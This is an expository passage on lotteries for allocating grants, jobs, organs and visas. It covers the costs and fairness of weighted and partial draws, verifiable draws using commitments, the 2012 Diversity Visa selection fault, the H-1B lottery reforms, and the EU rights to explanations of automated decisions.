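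The best cost data come from a different design, in which the draw comes before the review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied Freiraum, a German program for innovation in university teaching. In 2024, the program received 6,033 short outlines, drew 500 of them, and invited those applicants to write full proposals. Reviewers assessed the 461 proposals that arrived, and 152 got a grant.

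Luebber and colleagues used people's own estimates of their working hours to calculate that this process cost €4.19 million in staff time. They estimated that reviewing full proposals from everyone willing to write one would have cost €13.13 million, or 26% of the money available for grants. Nearly all the savings come from applicants writing fewer full proposals. An applicant and collaborators spent about 72 hours writing each one, while a reviewer spent under two hours reviewing it. A funder that holds the draw after the review can't save the writing time, because applicants have already written their full proposals.

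Applicants were almost evenly split on this design, with 49.6% preferring it and 47.8% preferring conventional review. Most liked the lower workload, but only 35% thought the lottery-first process was fairer and 25% expected it to fund better projects. About 16% of applicants answered the survey, and people who dislike lotteries may not have applied. Goldberg and colleagues cite surveys in which most scientists with doctorates supported some randomization in grant funding.

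Several funders report that their grants now go to a wider range of people:

| Scheme and group | Share of applicants, before and after | Share of awards, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Small Research Grants, Asian or Asian British | 13%, then 19% | 11%, then 17% |
| Small Research Grants, Black or Black British | 3%, then 4% | 2%, then 3% |
| Freiraum, women | 40.8%, then 45.1% | 38.0%, then 47.4% |

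At the British Academy, both groups' share of awards rose by about as much as their share of applicants. So most of the increase came from a change in who applied, and the draw did little to improve their chances once they had applied. The remaining gap may come from the quality threshold, which the Fellows still judge, or from chance.

At the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany, women received one in six grants before 2017. Under a partial lottery, they received one in four, which matched their share of applications. At Formas, 8.5% of women and 8.1% of men got a grant in the lottery round.

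The funders compared different years without controls, so other changes may have affected all of these figures. Freiraum's results are especially hard to interpret because its earlier system was first come, first served, which may have favored people with time to write quickly. The rise in women's share of its awards is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.8 to 17.8 percentage points.

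Even less is known about whether lotteries lead to better or worse research. The British Academy's grants last up to two years, and the academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because three years were too short to judge the results. The 65 winners and 155 losers in Formas's draw differ only by chance, so comparing their later work would show how much a grant helps. A funder could also test whether a panel would have chosen better by having one rank the applications before the draw, ignoring the ranking in the draw, and checking years later whether the highest-ranked winners did best.

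### Weighted lotteries for jobs, benefits and organs

The case for a grant lottery depends on applications being too close to rank. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that a lottery can be fairer even when one candidate is known to be slightly stronger.

They build on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is something a person is owed in fairness because of need, merit or desert. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a draw ignores the other's claim. A draw at least gives both a chance, which Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction". If equal claims deserve equal chances, he argues, it's implausible that a slightly weaker claim deserves no chance at all. He therefore favors a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get better chances but weaker ones still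 get some. If claims depend on the probability of survival, patients with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would have 51% and 49% chances of getting the kidney.

Jain and colleagues' second argument is that always choosing the highest scores repeats a model's mistakes about the same people. A model may score someone too low because its data contain few similar people or leave out relevant information. As with the uncertain product ratings discussed earlier, a lottery gives people a chance in proportion to how likely they are to belong among the winners.

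The harm grows when many organizations use similar scores. Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies used the same hiring-software vendor. They measure this harm with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects.

Suppose four employers each invite 250 of the same 1,000 applicants to an interview. If all four invite the 250 people with the highest scores, 750 applicants get no interview. If each employer instead draws 250 names with equal probability, only about 316 get none. A compromise is to invite the top 125 and draw the other 125 with equal probability from the next 250, which leaves about 641 without an interview. The draws only help if each employer holds its own, because a shared draw would exclude the same people everywhere.

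Early decisions can also affect later ones. A patient who gets good treatment has a longer life expectancy, which may give them priority for the next treatment. Jain and colleagues argue that spreading the early chances makes such advantages less likely to build up. They don't recommend lotteries for everything. For example, a random verdict would be unfair because a criminal court has to judge each defendant on the facts, not against other defendants.

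### What a weighted lottery gives up

The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery can produce great unfairness when claims are very unequal. In Jain and colleagues' version of the objection, two patients need the same kidney. One has a 99% chance of surviving with it and the other has a 1% chance, and the lottery occasionally gives it to the second.

This lottery lowers expected survival by 0.0098, the same amount as the lottery between patients at 51% and 49%, because it rarely picks the much weaker patient. The loss is largest between these extremes. With patients at 75% and 25%, expected survival falls from 0.75 to 0.625.

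A weighted lottery can do much more harm when there are many candidates. Suppose patients' survival probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and there is one organ for every hundred patients. If the organs go to the patients most likely to survive, the average survival rate is 99.5%. If they are allocated by a lottery among all the patients, weighted by survival probability, the rate is about 67%, so roughly 33 more of every 100 recipients would die.

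Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery, which gives some of the places to the strongest claims and holds a weighted draw among those nearest the cutoff. If half the organs go to the patients with the highest probabilities and a draw among the next 1% of patients decides the rest, the number of extra deaths falls to about one per 800 transplants. But 98.5% of patients then have no chance, including some whose claims are barely weaker than those in the draw. Broome's argument against ignoring slightly weaker claims applies to those patients too. The Clipped Linear Lottery would avoid the sudden drop by reducing the chance of selection gradually to zero.

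Jain and colleagues simulated selection with normally distributed claims and places for a quarter of the people. A well-chosen partial lottery reduced systemic exclusion by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers, and it lowered the expected benefit by about 2%.

The researchers also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records, aiming to support people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. About 44% of the people in the data stayed unemployed that long, compared with about 63% of the quarter with the highest predicted risk. The researchers trained 11 versions of each model on different halves of the training data. People whom all 11 versions placed in the top quarter got support, and those whom only some versions placed there entered a weighted draw for the remaining places. With random forests, the draw decided 32% of the places and lowered the share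 of recipients who needed support from 64.3% to 64.1%. With decision trees, whose predictions vary more, and places for only a tenth of the people, the share fell from 69.5% to 64.6%.

Randomizing loses some benefit unless the scores are wrong in ways that cancel the higher-scoring candidates' apparent lead. Jain and colleagues suggest that this loss may be an illusion when scores are uncertain, which is too strong, as Goldberg and colleagues' proof implies. A decision-maker who favors a draw for fairness should therefore expect to lose some benefit, though the loss may be very small near the cutoff.

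### Would better review be better than a draw?

If reviewers can't separate good applications, a funder could try to improve the reviews before using a lottery. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, tested a short training video on 75 professors of public health. Those who watched it used the NIH rating scale more accurately and agreed more with each other. But they rated summary descriptions written to match the scale, so the study shows that training helps people use a scale, which is easier than judging a real proposal.

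Choosing different reviewers may not reduce disagreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They looked at reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other, among other factors, and most of the effects were small.

Adding reviewers reduces noise more reliably, but it takes time. If a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.2, the average of four reviews has a reliability of 0.5, and sixteen reviews are needed to reach 0.8. A funder could limit the extra work to the applications that would otherwise enter a draw. Formas had 220 such applications, and twelve more reviews of each would mean 2,640 reviews. Freiraum's reviewers reported spending 1.9 hours per review on much shorter proposals. At that rate, choosing 65 projects would take about 5,000 more hours of experts' time.

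Whether those hours would be well spent depends on why scores predict so little near the funding line. More reviews would help if the NIH scores were poor predictors because each came from a few reviewers who happened to be strict or lenient. But if nobody can foresee which of two good projects will succeed, using sixteen reviewers would make the ranking more consistent but still no better than a lottery at identifying the more successful project.

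## What random choice costs and how it can be held to account

A lottery among similar applications saves reviewers' time, but it sometimes funds a worse project than the ranking would have. The efficiency cost of a random rule is the expected worth of what argmax would choose minus the expected worth of what the random rule chooses:

$$C = w_{\text{top}}-\sum_i p_i w_i=\sum_i p_i\,(w_{\text{top}}-w_i).$$

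Here $w_i$ is the expected worth of option i given all the evidence, $p_i$ is its probability under the random rule, and "top" is the highest-scoring option. With two options, the expected loss from choosing randomly is the chance of picking the lower-scoring one times the gap in expected worth. For a ranked list, the same comparison weights each item's worth by its exposure, as in the job-search example.

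We have to calculate the loss from random choice using true quality, because part of any gap in scores is error. Suppose that a funder tosses a coin between two applications, and that true quality and scoring error are both normally distributed.

| | Gap within the scoring error | Large, reliable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 7.2 and 7.0 | 9 and 5 |
| Standard deviation of true quality | 0.6 | 1.8 |
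| Standard deviation of scoring error | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fraction of the gap that is real, on average | 36% | 90% |
| Gap in expected worth | 0.072 | 3.6 |
| Chance that the lower scorer is really better | 46% | 4 in a million |
| Cost of a coin toss | 0.036 | 1.8 |

When the gap is small, a coin toss loses almost nothing on average. Using the raw scores would put the expected loss at 0.1, nearly three times too high. When the gap is large, one coin toss loses as much on average as fifty tosses between near-equals. Giving the stronger application a 90% chance would reduce the expected loss to 0.36, still ten times that of a coin toss between near-equals.

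Random choice can also do better than argmax when some scores are more reliable than others. In the earlier example of options A and B, argmax picked A although B's expected worth was 0.2 higher. Tossing a coin would gain 0.1 over argmax on average, but correcting the scores and always taking B would gain 0.2.

The formula counts only what each option is worth, so it leaves out things like users' annoyance at unpredictable photo crops, what a platform learns by exploring, and how hard it is to justify the result to someone who lost.

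### What people can demand of a decision

A rejected applicant may want to know why they lost, while an auditor may want to know whether the operator cheated. There are four separate demands:

| Demand | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| A reason | An explanation of the person's own case that they can understand and dispute |
| A reproducible result | Records from which someone else can get the same result |
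| Proof that nobody rigged the draw | Evidence that nobody could choose or foresee the outcome |
| Protection against repeated tries | One draw for the operator, and no extra chances for applicants who enter repeatedly |

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains why random choice makes cheating hard to prove. If a coin lands heads 99 times out of 100, nobody can show that a particular tails was improper, because an honest toss sometimes lands tails.

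An operator can also rerun a computer draw until they like the result. An applicant with a 30% chance in each draw has a 97% chance of winning at least one of ten. An operator who secretly ran ten draws and published one that a friend with those odds had won could therefore almost guarantee the friend a grant, and the published result would look ordinary.

### Making a draw verifiable

Kroll and colleagues propose several tools that together prevent this. A simple version works as follows:

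1. The operator publishes the rule and fixes the list of entrants and its order.
2. The operator picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it. A commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, a short code that hides the number but would expose any later change to it.
3. At a time announced in advance, a source outside the operator's control produces a public random number, for instance by rolling dice at a ceremony.
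4. A program combines the two numbers into a seed, a starting value from which it calculates every random number in the draw.
5. The operator reveals the secret number. Anyone with the list can then check it against the commitment, rebuild the seed and rerun the draw.

The draw is reproducible because the same seed always gives the same numbers. The public random number stops the operator from choosing the outcome. A commitment alone wouldn't, because an operator who already had the list could test a million secret numbers and commit to the one that gave the result they wanted. The secret number helps protect the draw if someone else foresees or influences the public one. The operator also has to fix the order of the list in advance, or they could move a favored applicant to a winning position.

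Public sources of randomness can fail too. Kroll and colleagues mention that someone could put ping-pong balls in a freezer and pick out the cold ones, and that the 1969 US draft lottery, which used birthdays, favored some months over others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes new random numbers every few minutes, but some people distrust it because of its links to the National Security Agency. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest mixing several sources, which can include numbers the applicants choose.

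If the list of applicants is private, the operator can publish cryptographic commitments to the program, the list and the result. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, can then show that the committed program produced that result from that list.

An operator who dislikes the outcome can still refuse to reveal the secret number, though everyone will see the refusal. Fake entrants are harder to rule out, and the operator could give their winning places to anyone. Reproducing a draw also doesn't prove that it was honest. Someone who repeats Formas's draw and gets the same result, for example, can't tell from that alone whether earlier draws were discarded.

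None of these tools gives the loser a reason for losing. Suppose an applicant has a 30% chance, so they win if the program assigns them a number below 0.30, and they get 0.62. They can confirm that the number is correct, but it has nothing to do with their application, so it gives them nothing to dispute or improve. The funder can explain only why the application entered the draw and why there was a draw. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that applying a rule consistently doesn't make it a good rule.

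### The Diversity Visa draw that wasn't random

Each year, the US Diversity Visa program offers about 50,000 immigrant visas to people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. The law requires the State Department to issue them in random order. For the 2012 program, the department received almost 15 million entries over 30 days in late 2010. It posted the results on May 1, 2011, and blocked access to them four days later, after complaints that nearly all the winners had applied in the first two days. About 22,000 winners had already seen their results.

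The appeals court's judgment in *Smirnov v. Clinton* (D.C. Circuit, 2012) describes the fault. A program was supposed to shuffle the entries within each region, but it selected them in the order the computer had stored them. As a result, 98% of the winning entries came from the first two days of the 30-day entry period. If entries had arrived evenly, a fair draw would have taken about 7% of its winners from those days. The other 2% won only because the database had placed some later entries in gaps between earlier ones.

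According to the State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011), the office responsible had switched from commercial software that had worked for years to a contractor's new program. The tests checked each region's limit and the total number of winners, but not whether the order was random. The program also picked several members of the same families.

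A recorded seed would not have been enough to catch this error, because a program that ignores its seed still gives the same result on every run. To find the fault, a tester would have had to change the seed and see whether the winners changed, or compare the winners' application dates with everyone else's.

The department voided the results and announced the winners of a new draw in July. Some of the first winners sued, most of whom had not won the new draw. The court upheld the annulment because the first draw had broken the department's own regulation. It added that restoring the winners of the first draw would be at least as unfair to the winners of the second.

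Annulling a draw also gives the operator another try, so the operator has to show that the first draw broke the rules and didn't merely produce unwelcome winners. In this case, the evidence was a former official's sworn account of the software. Kroll and colleagues note that outsiders couldn't have checked the lottery by rerunning it, because the software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, which would have supplied different ones each time. They recommend that the department publish commitments to its code and entries before the draw and take the seed from a public source.

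### H-1B visas: how many chances each person gets

The H-1B visa lets US employers hire foreign workers for specialized jobs. New visas that are subject to the annual cap are limited to 85,000, and employers register the workers they want to hire. When there are too many registrations, the government holds a lottery.

Until 2024, the H-1B visa lottery selected registrations rather than people, so a worker registered by five companies had five chances. If each registration had a 20% chance of selection, that worker's chance was about 67%. Extra registrations also lowered everyone else's chances. In *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024), the Department of Homeland Security reported serious concerns that some companies were working together to register the same people. Its reform entered each worker once, however many companies registered them, and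 barred workers from being registered under more than one passport.

A second reform deliberately made workers' chances unequal again. DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) gives each worker from one entry at the lowest of four wage levels to four at the highest. The level depends on how the offered wage compares with wages for the same occupation in the same area. If companies register the same worker at different levels, the lowest one counts, according to the law firm Seyfarth, so additional offers still can't raise a worker's chances.

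| Visas for fiscal year | Selection rule | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Equal chance for each registration | 780,884 in total |
| 2026 | Equal chance for each worker | 343,981 properly submitted |
| 2027 | One to four entries for each worker | 211,600 properly submitted |

The 2024 figure comes from DHS and the later ones from the Miami Herald's *H-1B Visa Applications Drop 38 Percent as USCIS Favors Master's Degrees* (2026). The first drop, about 56%, is slightly overstated because the 2024 total includes invalid registrations. That drop also spans two years, so the one-person-one-entry rule may not explain all of it.

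The second drop probably had less to do with the weighting than with the $100,000 fee that the government imposed in September 2025 on employers hiring H-1B workers from abroad. Immigration lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the fee was the main reason for the smaller pool, as reported in *Workers' H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026). Litigation had temporarily blocked the fee by October 2026, according to a congressional report described in IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026).

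The fee also makes it hard to tell what the weighting achieved. The share of selected workers with advanced US degrees rose from 57% to 71.5%. But the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) estimates that only 11.5% of workers subject to the fee have a master's degree or higher, compared with 63.8% of those not subject to it. It also estimates that the fee reduces the share of the pool subject to it from about 60% to between 31% and 46%. If the fee deters workers with and without such degrees equally, it would raise the share of the pool with a master's degree or higher from about 32% to between 40% and 48%, even without weighting. That could account for much or all of the rise among selected workers.

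Four entries don't always give a worker four times the chance of selection. If each entry has a 10% chance, four entries give a 34% chance, 3.4 times as much as one entry. If the pool shrinks until each entry has a 30% chance, four entries give a 76% chance, only 2.5 times as much as one.

The weights also rely on wage levels, which are a poor proxy for pay across the whole program because each level compares pay within one occupation and area. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025) gives the example of an exercise physiologist in Jacksonville, Florida, who earns $55,000 and gets four entries, while a software developer in San Francisco who earns $155,000 gets one.

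Critics of the H-1B visa lottery want to replace it with a ranking by salary. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports this change, estimated that the weighted lottery would raise the median salary of H-1B workers by only 3%, from $92,000 to $95,000. It also estimated that replacing the earlier, unweighted lottery could raise the program's economic value by 88%. If so, the unweighted lottery produced only 53% of the value available from the same number of visas.

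That estimate depends on treating economic value as the goal. DHS kept a lottery so that employers could still hire at every wage level. A strict ranking by wage level, one of the alternatives in the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Effects of the New (March 2026) H-1B Visa Lottery* (2026), would give out visas from the highest level down, so workers at the lowest level would get them only if some were left over.

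### What European law requires

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people generally have a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organization can make such decisions if a contract requires them, the law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

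In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what that phrase requires, in a case involving the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used and how. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula isn't. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

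Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers significant harmful decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a person makes the final decision. The right was originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission later proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems.

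The 2025 case concerned a credit score, not a lottery, so it is uncertain how courts would treat a random step. A funder could probably explain such a decision by separating the part based on the applicant's information from the random part. For example, it could tell an applicant which information it used, that their average score of 6.5 gave them a 60% chance of funding, and that one more point would have raised this to 80%. It would also explain why it used a draw and how the applicant could check it. This resembles the explanation the court suggested, except that different data would have changed the applicant's chance rather than the result itself.

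A simple program that draws names with fixed chances is probably not an AI system under the act. A model that scores people to set those chances may be one, so adding a random draw would not remove the duty to explain the model's part.

The right to contest a decision is harder to apply when the decision was made by a random draw. If a human reviewer gives every dissatisfied applicant a second draw, people who complain get an extra chance. It is fairer to record each applicant's random number and reuse it if the funder corrects a mistake. Suppose applicants win if their number is below their chance of a grant, and someone with a 30% chance draws 0.62. If the funder finds that it misread the application and the chance should have been 70%, the applicant wins with the same number. The funder then needs either money for an extra grant or a rule for deciding whose grant to withdraw.

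### When an exact score hides an arbitrary choice

A funder that uses argmax can tell a rejected applicant that their application scored 7.0 and the last successful one scored 7.2. This correctly states how the funder decided, but it suggests a difference in quality that the funder can barely detect. In the first coin-toss example, if new reviewers scored both applications with the same accuracy, the order would reverse about 48% of the time. A lottery would make the role of chance clear, even though it appears to give rejected applicants a worse reason.

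An operator can also manipulate a system that has no random step. They could try ten scoring models and adopt the one that ranks a friend first. Rerunning that model would not reveal the manipulation, because it would produce the same ranking. The remedy, as with a draw, is for the organization to publish a commitment to its decision rule well before it knows whose cases the rule will decide, as Kroll and colleagues recommend.

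A lottery can become an excuse for careless review. If a funder barely reads 500 applications before drawing lots, applicants get neither a fair assessment nor a useful reason for rejection. When the gap between scores is large and reliable, as with the scores of 9 and 5, the reviewers' assessment does justify rejection and may help the applicant improve the next application. A funder can check how reliable its ranking is by having new reviewers score a sample of applications near the cutoff. If the new scores reverse the order in almost half the pairs, the funder is already running something close to a lottery without telling applicants.
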